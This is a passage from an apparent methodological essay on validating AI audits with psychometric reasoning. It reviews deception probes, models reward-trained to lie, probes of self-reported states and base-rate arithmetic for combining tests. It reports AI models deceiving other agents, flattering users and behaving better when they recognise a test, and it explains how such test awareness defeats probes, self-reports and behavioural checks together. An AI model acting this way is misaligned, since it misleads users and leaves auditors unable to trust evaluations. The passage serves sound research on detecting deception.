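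Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confusions in eight published truth, lie and deception probes, which differed mainly in their training data. They built three test sets in which truth conflicts with another property. In the first, the model is told to answer a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. In the second, truth conflicts with how likely the model was to give an answer, and in the third, with the stated beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, though its designers had also written the tests.

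Many of the eight probes also did badly when models played characters such as flat-earthers, especially when true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by that standard but may be accurately measuring a different construct.

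### Opposite scores from the same activations

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to show how completely training data can determine what a probe appears to read. The prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the other digit. In conversations with allies, the true digit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations to read the truth gets the same labels as one trained to read the required answer, so the two probes are identical. In conversations with rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true digit, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

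Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma 2 9B model on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of .006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true digit was therefore still fully readable, and the first probe's low score did not show that the model had learned to hide it.

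The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data. The prompt also stated the digit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the digit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still read the inferred digit perfectly, but only from about layer 24, while it could read a stated digit by layer 4. That model was instructed to deceive rather than trained to do so through rewards.

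Jayabahu found a similar problem without any reward training, by varying the instruction that told Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe on ally conversations for each of 14 instructions, the AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from .080 to 1.000. When he trained one probe on a reference instruction and applied it unchanged to all 14, the AUROCs ranged from .875 to 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on fresh ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored .080 and the reference probe scored .986.

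Researchers usually test a probe on new examples like those it was trained on. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this test is closer to a check of reliability than of validity. If two properties always occur together in those examples, even perfect accuracy cannot show which one the probe is detecting.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. They took 16 kinds from a published taxonomy and had a language model write one pair of honest and deceptive instructions for each. They added seven control pairs on topics such as jokes and role-play, then trained one probe on each pair, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The probes scored the model's replies in ten data sets. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, and the others included deliberate underperformance on tests and attempts to convince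 a user of something. The researchers pooled the replies, correlated the probes' scores and grouped the probes that agreed.

| Probes in the group | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | .85 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | .59 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, lying under pressure | .53 |
| Counterfeit | (alone) |
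| Seven controls | .47 to .84 |

Each kind of deception has only one pair of instructions, so a low correlation between two probes could reflect either differences between the kinds of deception or the way the instructions describe them. The groups therefore may not represent different forms of deception inside the model.

The counterfeit and forgery probes show how much the wording of the instructions could matter. The counterfeit instruction tells the model to make up fake sources or evidence, and the forgery instruction tells it to fabricate details or evidence, which is nearly the same act. Yet the forgery probe agrees closely with the probe for white lies, while the counterfeit probe belongs to no group. Their honest instructions differ more, since the one for counterfeit says to cite only sources that exist and the one for forgery says to admit when a claim cannot be verified. Because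 a probe learns the contrast between its two instructions, the forgery probe may partly detect a lack of caution.

In a separate analysis, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5 per cent for the facts and 2.7 per cent for the layer. The instructions explained a similar share (71.0 per cent) in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers conclude that probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The result does show that the facts hardly matter, but each pair of instructions sets both the kind of deception and the wording, so the 70.6 per cent includes the effects of both.

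The researchers also generated new scenarios for each kind of deception, worded differently from the training instructions, and these give better evidence that the kinds really differ. The probe trained on a given kind ranked among the best three for that kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The probes therefore detect something about the kind of deception that carries over to new wording. Many of them also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, whichever kind they were trained on, which suggests a common element.

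The general-purpose probe, trained using instructions to be honest or dishonest, had an AUROC of .374 on MASK questions about well-known facts. The probe for lying under pressure reached .697 on the same questions, although the researchers picked it after seeing the results. In one example, the general-purpose probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it would resemble the probe in Jayabahu's game, whose scores followed the required answer, but Jayabahu did not test whether the low AUROC has the same cause.

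### One kind of truth or several

A simple way to separate constructs from wording would be to write several pairs of instructions for each kind of deception. If the kinds are real, probes for the same kind should correlate more strongly than probes for different kinds. The result would still depend on the texts that the probes scored, because the correlation between two linear probes is

r = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

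where wₐ and w_b are the two lists of weights and Σ describes how the activations vary together across the test texts. A different set of texts has a different Σ, so two probes whose weights never change can agree on one data set and disagree on another.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use the same formula under another name to measure how similar two probes are. In Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, while the plain angle between the two probes' weights explained 56 per cent. The 98 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because a probe trained on the test data already separates true from false there almost perfectly, and any probe that agrees with it must also do well.

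Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's statements, but were close to chance (about .55) on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all these kinds together worked well on every one. Poor transfer therefore does not prove that the kinds have nothing in common, although by the usual logic of convergent validity it would suggest that sycophantic lying is a different construct.

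The combined probe's success does not prove that different kinds of lie share a signal. With thousands of activations to weight, the probe could add up several separate signals, each useful for one kind of lie. Ying and colleagues removed the signals that worked for every kind and still found others that worked well for one kind but were near chance for the rest. They conclude that general and specific signals coexist. When they pushed the model's activations along the direction of a specific signal, its confidence in correct answers rose, but pushing along the direction of the general signal made performance slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be information that a probe can detect but the model does not use when it answers.

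### Ratings and probes of the same states

The closest thing to a multitrait-multimethod matrix with probes is *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which measured states such as happiness rather than attitudes or deception. It studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, without taking a position on whether models have experiences. The researchers trained each probe on replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was right now. They read the probes over the model's last reply, before the question, and again just before the model wrote the number.

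The matrix gives the averages for wellbeing and focus across the eight models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from before the question and the second from after it.

| | Wellbeing, rating | Focus, rating | Wellbeing, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Focus, rating** | .42 | | |
| **Wellbeing, probe** | .11 / .33 | – | |
| **Focus, probe** | – | .03 / .09 | −.05 / .16 |

The figures relating each rating to its own probe are standardised regression slopes, which can be read roughly as correlations. The paper reports the values for the two blank cells separately for each model. In Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, the focus rating was much more strongly related to the wellbeing probe (.67) than to the focus probe (.03).

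The matrix fails Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity. Ratings of two different states correlate more strongly than a rating and a probe of the same state, even after the question. If each rating reflected only its own probed state, the two ratings would correlate at about .33 × .16 × .09, or .005. They correlate at .42, so almost all of that correlation must come from something else the ratings share. If the two states are unrelated and this shared component affects both ratings equally, it accounts for 42 per cent of the variance in each.

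Martorell and Bianchi calculated the correlations within each model and removed the average for each turn, so a model's fixed habit of choosing high numbers cannot explain them. The shared component has to vary from one conversation to another.

| Pair | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | .34 | .52 | .28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | .42 | −.05 | .16 |
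| Interest and focus | .44 | −.02 | .24 |
| Wellbeing and impulsivity | .10 | −.25 | −.26 |
| Interest and impulsivity | .11 | −.53 | −.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −.03 | −.27 | −.14 |

The ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rise and fall together, while impulsivity mostly varies separately. This looks like a halo effect. A conversation that is going well may raise the ratings of every desirable quality, and impulsivity is not clearly desirable. The ratings could also share the influence of a real internal state that the four probes do not isolate, such as a general positive one. For wellbeing and interest, the probes correlate at least about as strongly as the ratings, so no rating effect is needed to explain the .34 correlation.

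Noise in the probes may explain some of the weak correlations, since a noisy probe would correlate weakly with everything and the focus probes were among the worst at separating test sentences. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the focus probes clearly distinguished replies written "in the most focused way possible" from deliberately distracted ones. Before the question, they also correlated at −.27 with the impulsivity probes.

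Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as far. Scores at the start of successive replies had a median correlation of .50, but scores at the start of the rating and at the start of the next ordinary reply correlated at only .12.

The stronger link between probe and rating after the question (.33 for wellbeing, compared with .11 before it) is poor evidence of convergence, because the researchers read the probe from the same activations that produce the rating. The probe may therefore partly detect the number the model is about to write. An experiment on Llama 3.2 3B suggests that the ratings depend little on the model's state before the question. Adding the wellbeing probe's direction to the activations only before the question barely changed the rating, while adding it from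 the question onward raised the rating by about half a point. Even after the question, a rating was more closely related to the probe for the same state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, about as many as expected by chance.

Larger models gave ratings that were less correlated with one another, by .18 per doubling in size among the Llama models and .07 among the Gemma models. But their ratings did not become more specific to the matching probe, so weakly correlated ratings don't guarantee that each one measures the state it names.

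### Probes, behaviour and self-reports together

No study appears to have measured several motives for deception, such as pleasing a user and earning a reward, each with probes, behaviour and self-reports. Existing studies cover parts of that design. Contreras also used a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare the questionnaire for models with a standard personality questionnaire, but both are self-reports. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) has a fuller matrix, with six personality traits and three methods, but no probes. On its main data set, different measures of the same trait correlated at .73 on average, and 68 per cent of 360 tests met all of the study's Campbell–Fiske criteria. However, the models were playing assigned characters, and characters written to differ are much easier to rank than models that behave alike.

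*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests how well probes and self-reports detect whether a model's answer under pressure matches the belief that researchers had elicited from it. In Qwen3.5 9B and larger models, one type of probe and a score based on the model's self-report were both nearly perfect. In three other models, including the smaller Qwen3.5 2B, the probe did better. Probes and self-reports can therefore agree when the question is definite and the model is capable enough. However, the belief used as the standard was also elicited from the model, which may have favoured the self-report.

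*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four AI agents choose among three rooms with food and one "death room", and only one agent knows which room is which. Across eight models, the informed agent deceived the others in 73 per cent of games, under a broad definition that includes staying silent. The researchers also added an "honesty" direction, which other researchers had extracted from different scenarios, to the activations of Qwen3.6 27B. Deception fell from 86 per cent of games to none at the strongest setting. The study did not test whether a probe could identify the games in which the informed agent deceived the others.

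That result links an internal direction to behaviour in a new setting, but changing behaviour is a different test from predicting it. In an instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu found that a probe trained on both allies and rivals detected the truth better than the ally-trained probe, but pushing activations along its direction moved the rate of truthful answers to one kind of question only between .37 and .52. Pushing along the ally-trained probe's direction moved that rate between .16 and .93. A full matrix would therefore need probe scores recorded during the behaviour, self-reports from separate copies of the conversation, and at least two independently written probes for each motive, to distinguish differences between motives from differences between training prompts.

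## How to read disagreement among measures

Low agreement between two measures of an attitude has at least six possible explanations, and several can apply at once. Each predicts something besides the low correlation, so researchers can often rule some of them out.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that helps separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Parts of the same task disagree with each other | Add trials and see whether agreement rises as the attenuation formula predicts |
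| Change between occasions | A task agrees with itself within a session but not weeks later | Compare two tasks done on the same day with the same tasks done on different days |
| Method variance | Scores on unrelated topics correlate when the task is the same | Measure unrelated attitudes with each task, or match the tasks one feature at a time |
| Different thresholds | Almost everyone who does the harder thing also does the easier one | Count the reversals |
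| A construct with several parts | Unlike tasks agree if they concern the same part | Use two unlike tasks for each part, and outcomes specific to that part |
| No such construct | Reliable tasks with matched content still disagree | Change what should alter the construct and see whether all the tasks respond |

### Telling the explanations apart

Random error is the first thing to check, because an unreliable task can't correlate strongly with other measures. In the Texas study of self-esteem, random error could account for the low correlations of the least reliable tasks, but not for the low correlation between the IAT and the initials task.

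The error in one person's score can be large even on a fairly reliable task. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) reanalysed six of the seven tasks that Bar-Anan and Nosek had given to 23,413 people. For each participant, they drew trials at random from that person's results, allowing repeats, and rescored the task. They did this 2,000 times and used the spread of scores to calculate a 95 per cent interval. For a race IAT score of .35, which the Project Implicit website used as its cut-off for "moderate" bias, the interval ran from .02 to .68. For a score of 0, it ran from −.38 to .38. The IAT was still the best of the six at distinguishing a participant's score from neutral, and did so for 58 percentage points more participants than evaluative priming.

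These intervals cover only the noise within one session. The usual formula for the error in a single score can also cover change between sessions, depending on which reliability goes into it:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If IAT scores have a standard deviation of .40, the average internal consistency of .80 gives an interval of about ±.35, close to the one Cummins and Hussey found. The average retest reliability of .50 widens it to ±.55.

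Whether that extra uncertainty counts as error depends on what the task is supposed to measure. In *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue that indirect measures capture whatever evaluation comes to mind in a particular situation. People's situations change in different ways, so how they rank relative to one another should change too. As support, they cite a 2008 study by Gschwendner, Hofmann and Schmitt, in which retest correlations rose to a level typical of stable traits when the task included images of a relevant setting. So people might differ consistently within one setting but not across settings.

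If the attitude itself changes from week to week, two tasks done on the same day should agree better than tasks done weeks apart. In the Ohio State study of racial attitudes, same-day tasks agreed only slightly better, so most of the change was probably specific to each task. But the study did not control the situations in which students came to the laboratory, so it could not test whether people differ consistently within a fixed setting.

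Disagreement that persists when both tasks are stable points to method variance, different thresholds or a problem with the construct. Method variance shows up when scores agree only because they come from the same procedure, as with the two halves of the go/no-go task in the study by Falk and colleagues. Method variance can also hide a shared attitude. Campbell and Fiske warned that a zero correlation may come from two influences that cancel out. If a shared attitude adds .25 to the correlation between two tasks, but a habit such as caution raises scores on one and lowers them on the other, the correlation could be zero.

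If measures disagree because they have different thresholds, as Campbell proposed for the hotel owners, hardly anyone should do the harder thing without also doing the easier one. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, build a general model of attitudes on this idea. The idea does not explain the disagreement between the IAT and priming, because their graded scores rank people differently.

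### Several parts or none

The last two explanations are the hardest to separate, because both predict near-zero correlations between reliable tasks. Holroyd and Sweetman, in *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Bias*, cite the weak correlations among indirect measures as one reason to think that "implicit bias" covers several different processes. They also point out that implicit biases do not all relate to people's stated beliefs in the same way. Banaji and Hardin found in 1996 that associations between gendered pronouns and jobs were as strong in people who scored low on sexist beliefs as in those who scored high. Devine, however, reported in 2002 that people who considered it important in itself to act without prejudice showed less bias on race IATs. Claims about how implicit bias relates to explicit belief may therefore apply to only some biases.

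The two findings in this comparison differ in both topic and task, and either difference could explain the contrast. A study by Amodio and Devine (2006) avoids part of this problem by using two IATs on race, one about good and bad and one about stereotypes of mental and physical ability. Any difference between their results is less likely to come from the procedure. Holroyd and Sweetman accept that implicit associations differ in which behaviour they influence, but they reject the usual explanation that some associations concern meaning and others feeling. They don't propose another classification, and their practical advice doesn't need one. They advise researchers to test a method for reducing bias on each bias, because a method that reduces one may not reduce another.

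Machery (2021) reads similar evidence more pessimistically in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*. He argues that indirect measures have problems with validity, reliability and predictive power, and that it is unclear whether what they measure affects behaviour at all. In his view, these problems cast doubt on implicit bias as a construct. More correlations of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because supporters of the several-parts reading can always propose another part, and sceptics can always attribute modest agreement to a shared method.

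Experiments can help show whether measures that rank people differently still have something in common. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) describes how neuroscientists established that functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks brain activity by stimulating a macaque's brain directly and checking that the scan changed accordingly. The equivalent for attitudes would be to give people new information about an unfamiliar group and see which tasks' scores change. If scores on an IAT, a priming task and the AMP all shifted in the same direction, the tasks would probably have something in common. If only one shifted, the information may have affected something specific to that task.

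A shift in the score alone is not enough, though. A 2019 meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues found that experimental changes in indirect measures did not produce corresponding changes in behaviour, and Machery treats this as evidence against the construct. Gawronski and colleagues reply that no task measures a single process, so an experiment might change a score through a process that does not affect the behaviour. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a convincing experiment needs several different kinds of task, because a shift in any one of them could always come from a process unrelated to the behaviour.

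### What a dissociation shows

Psychologists often call disagreement between measures a "dissociation", a word that suggests two separate systems in the mind. Greenwald and Nosek (2008), in *Attitudinal Dissociation*, begin with a case where that conclusion is justified. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. If a word then flashes to the left of where the patient is looking, the patient can pick it out of a list by pointing with the left hand but not with the right. A word on the right produces the opposite result. This happens because each hand depends on a different half of the brain, and only one half has received the word.

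The evidence about attitudes is much less clear. In data from more than 10,000 people on preference for the young over the old, Greenwald and Nosek found three signs of dissociation between the IAT and self-reports. The two measures correlated at only .16. The average preference for the young was 1.35 standard deviations above neutral on the IAT but only .39 on self-reports. Older respondents reported less preference for the young (r = −.19), while IAT scores were unrelated to age (r = −.01). None of these signs appeared in data on preference for George W. Bush over John Kerry in the 2004 American election, where the two measures correlated at .73, had almost the same average and varied in the same way with education.

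Greenwald and Nosek consider the three signs together more convincing than a low correlation alone, which may only mean that one of the measures is poor. But they argue that no behavioural evidence can establish how many attitudes a person has stored in memory. One stored attitude could produce different scores through different mental processes, just as ice and steam behave very differently but consist of the same molecule. Strong agreement between measures doesn't settle the question either. If people could guess their siblings' IAT scores accurately, the guesses would correlate highly with the scores, even though the two come from different brains.

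Greenwald and Nosek still hold that psychologists need two constructs, implicit and explicit attitudes, whatever underlies them. This requires an unusual combination of evidence. The measures must have enough in common to count as measures of attitudes, yet relate differently to other variables. Greenwald and Nosek found both in an early version of the 2009 meta-analysis, where the IAT and self-reports each predicted behaviour, but social pressure weakened only the self-reports' predictions. They also thought the IAT was especially useful for predicting unplanned behaviour.

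The largest meta-analysis has since weakened that last point by finding that the IAT predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well. Gawronski and colleagues suggest that random error could hide a real difference. Researchers often record spontaneous behaviour only once but combine several observations of deliberate behaviour, so the spontaneous measure is less reliable. They add that a 2012 meta-analysis did find the expected difference when it compared the two kinds of behaviour within the same studies. An experiment could test the random-error explanation by recording both kinds equally often.

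Even if the IAT and self-reports measure different constructs, other indirect tasks do not necessarily measure the same construct as the IAT. It is easy to confuse measures with constructs here, and *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* lists this confusion first. Indirect tasks differ in how automatic the responses are and in what knowledge they draw on, so calling them all "implicit" does not mean they measure the same construct.

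Greenwald and Nosek contrast attitudes with the halves of the brain, which surgeons can physically separate. They allow that the position might change if psychologists could tie attitudes to known physical structures. Researchers can already read and alter a language model's activations, so the question may be easier to answer for language models. But two probes trained on different examples can still give opposite readings of the same activations.

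### Averages and rankings

Measures can give similar results for a group as a whole but different results for its individual members, as four of the tasks in the Texas study did. They can also rank people identically but produce different averages, if one task adds the same amount to everyone's score.

Sripada (2022) argues that critics of the IAT have confused the question of whether implicit attitudes exist with the question of whether we can measure individual differences in them. Like the IAT, the Stroop task ranks people poorly, yet its effect is so dependable that psychologists accept it as evidence that reading is automatic. White Americans show a similarly dependable delay on the race IAT when "Black" shares a key with good words. Sripada concludes that automatic associations with social groups exist even if the IAT is a poor way to compare individuals.

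He suggests that most people may have associations of similar strength. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor", and psychologists think this link is about equally strong in everyone who speaks the language.

That explanation fits only some of the evidence about the IAT. If people barely differed, their scores should also be inconsistent within a session, but the race IAT in the large study had an internal consistency of .86, so participants differed reliably in something. That might have been how they coped with the task rather than their attitude, in which case Sripada could still be right about the association. The average is also imperfect evidence, because a procedure can push everyone's score in the same direction. Some researchers have attributed the race effect to how familiar or noticeable the categories are. Sripada considers these explanations unsuccessful,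 but they show that a dependable average is not enough to establish what caused it.

The distinction matters for language models because an audit of a single model is usually meant to measure a level. A developer wants to know how often the model deceives users, not whether it does so more than 20 other models. Suppose all 20 deceive users in between 1 and 2 per cent of conversations. Two good tests could give about the right level for every model and still rank the models almost at random. It is also possible for two tests to rank the models identically while one reports four times as much deception as the other.

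Correlations across models therefore apply only partly to an audit. They can reveal that a test reflects the length of a model's replies or its grader's preferences, which probably also affect the score of the model under audit, but they cannot show whether a score of 3 per cent is accurate. In the study of Chilean surnames, for example, the averages were far more informative than the correlation across models.

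Thresholds also affect the measured level of a behaviour. A model might deceive in 40 per cent of games where nobody checks its statements and in 2 per cent of games where another player does. Both figures could be correct, but neither would be the model's general rate of deception. To interpret either figure, an auditor needs to know what results the same test gives for models whose behaviour is already established.

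### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a hidden motive to deceive their users. Researchers have three tests, each of which flags 60 per cent of these bad models and 20 per cent of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, a single test flags 30 of the 50 bad ones and 190 of the 950 good ones, so 30 of the 220 flagged models, or about 14 per cent, are bad.

The meaning of three flags depends on how the tests are related. If the tests are independent, all three flag 21.6 per cent (.6 × .6 × .6) of bad models and only .8 per cent of good ones. If the second and third tests repeat the first, three flags give no more evidence than one. The table also shows what happens when one particular test flags a model and the other two do not.

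| Results | Bad models with these results | Good models with these results | Chance that such a model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags from independent tests | 10.8 | 7.6 | 59% |
| Three flags from tests that repeat one another | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| One flag, two tests without a flag | 4.8 | 121.6 | 4% |
| The same, if the two tests without a flag catch only 25% of bad models | 16.9 | 121.6 | 12% |

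In the third row, the two negative results outweigh the flag and leave the model slightly less suspect than before testing. In the last row, the negative results barely matter, because the tests that gave them flag bad models only slightly more often than good ones (25 per cent against 20 per cent). A majority vote among the tests would clear the model in both cases.

The calculation uses a rule that *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) states in general form. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A flag here has a ratio of .6/.2, or 3. Three flags have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, but only if the tests are independent given whether the model is bad. This means that among bad models, a flag on one test must not make a flag on another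 more likely, and the same must hold among good models.

Using different equipment or theories does not guarantee this kind of independence. Starting in the 1950s, biologists saw a structure in bacteria that they called the mesosome. They found it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells prepared in several ways, and reported it in living bacteria too. Biochemists even purified it. Most biologists now think the sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon call such agreement "pseudorobustness" because the methods shared a source of error.

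They also show that a second piece of supporting evidence can leave a hypothesis less likely than the first did alone. Suppose two tests each flag 60 per cent of bad models and 20 per cent of good ones. They look for different kinds of deception, so both flag only 20 per cent of bad models. They also share a faulty grader that causes many of their false alarms, so both flag 10 per cent of good models. A bad model is then twice as likely as a good one to be flagged by both tests, and the chance that a model with two flags is bad is about 10 per cent, compared with 14 per cent after one flag. *Against methodological gambling* notes that, in formal models, the value of varied evidence has turned out to be limited, contrary to what many scientists and philosophers assume.

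Kuorikoski and Marchionni are more optimistic, because they don't require complete independence. Agreement supports a conclusion to the extent that the methods are unlikely to share errors about the thing in question. For example, fMRI brain scans detect blood oxygen, while magnetoencephalography detects electrical currents. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a region is active, but much less so as evidence of what the person is thinking, because both then rely on the same assumptions about what each region does. Two tests of a language model might likewise be independent evidence that it gave a false answer but not that it meant to deceive.

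A condition that *Robustness Reexamined* quotes from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach is useful for choosing the next test. Each new method should help decide between the hypothesis and a rival explanation that earlier results left open. If a grader may have misread a model's blunt replies as hostile, ten more tests with that grader add little. It would be better to have people read the same replies.

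Philosophers disagree about what to do when methods conflict. Stegenga argues that agreement among methods helps little in such cases, because scientists have no general way to combine different kinds of evidence. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, uses examples from clinical research to argue that comparing methods can still be useful. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that scientists rarely have an exact rule for combining results, and say that scientists should be only as confident as their knowledge of each method's reliability allows. When nobody knows which method is more reliable, they recommend suspending judgement. Weighting each test equally does not avoid the problem, because that is also a judgement about reliability.

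### What tests of AI models may share

The most obvious shared influence is the prompt. Even when Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, both had the same system prompt and settings. An instruction such as "be careful" could make a model both describe itself as careful and act carefully. Agreement would then show how the model behaves under that instruction, but not necessarily in general use.

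Tests can also share a grader. In the study by Contreras, language models' ratings of responsiveness matched the self-reports better than people's ratings did. Using one language model to grade several tests could make them agree more than they should.

The influence of training on self-descriptions is harder to remove. If developers train a model on text that describes it as honest, it may call itself honest, associate its own name with honest words and recommend honesty to others. One set of training examples could determine the results of all three tasks, yet the model could behave differently in situations the examples do not cover. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite evidence that models, like people, skew their questionnaire answers toward what is socially desirable.

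A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, this will affect more than one kind of task. The model may give reassuring answers about itself and avoid deception in the behavioural test. A probe would then correctly detect no deception, because none took place. Comparing the methods will not expose this method variance, because they all share it.

Suppose, in the example of the three tests, that 40 per cent of bad models recognise when they are being tested, and that each test flags these models 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as good models. If each test flags about 87 per cent of the other bad models, it still catches 60 per cent of bad models overall, as before. Three results without a flag would reduce the chance that a model is bad from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent if the tests were independent, but only to about 2.1 per cent with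 shared recognition. A hundred more results without a flag would leave the chance at about 2.1 per cent, because the tests cannot distinguish bad models that recognise them from good models.

Researchers would have to count how often the tests miss the same bad models, because each test studied separately has the expected success rate. They could also compare an obvious test with an otherwise identical task that resembles ordinary use. A difference in behaviour would suggest that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, but similar behaviour might only mean that the model recognised both as tests.

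Several tests might also miss a motive that the model does not represent as its own. This is an inference from how the tests work, not a published finding. Suppose training rewarded a model for pleasing users, and it now adjusts its advice to their opinions without representing this as an aim. It could truthfully deny any intention to flatter. A probe trained on instructions to deceive might give the model a low score, because nothing in the model resembles following such an instruction. Only comparing the advice it gives users with different opinions would show the tendency.

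The self-report and the probe would then agree for a reason unrelated to whether the model flatters people. If neither flags models that flatter more often than models that don't, their negative results are uninformative, and the chance that a model flagged by the behavioural test flatters people stays at 14 per cent instead of falling to 4. Researchers could check this by training some models to flatter using only rewards, without describing the tendency to them, and recording which tests detect it.
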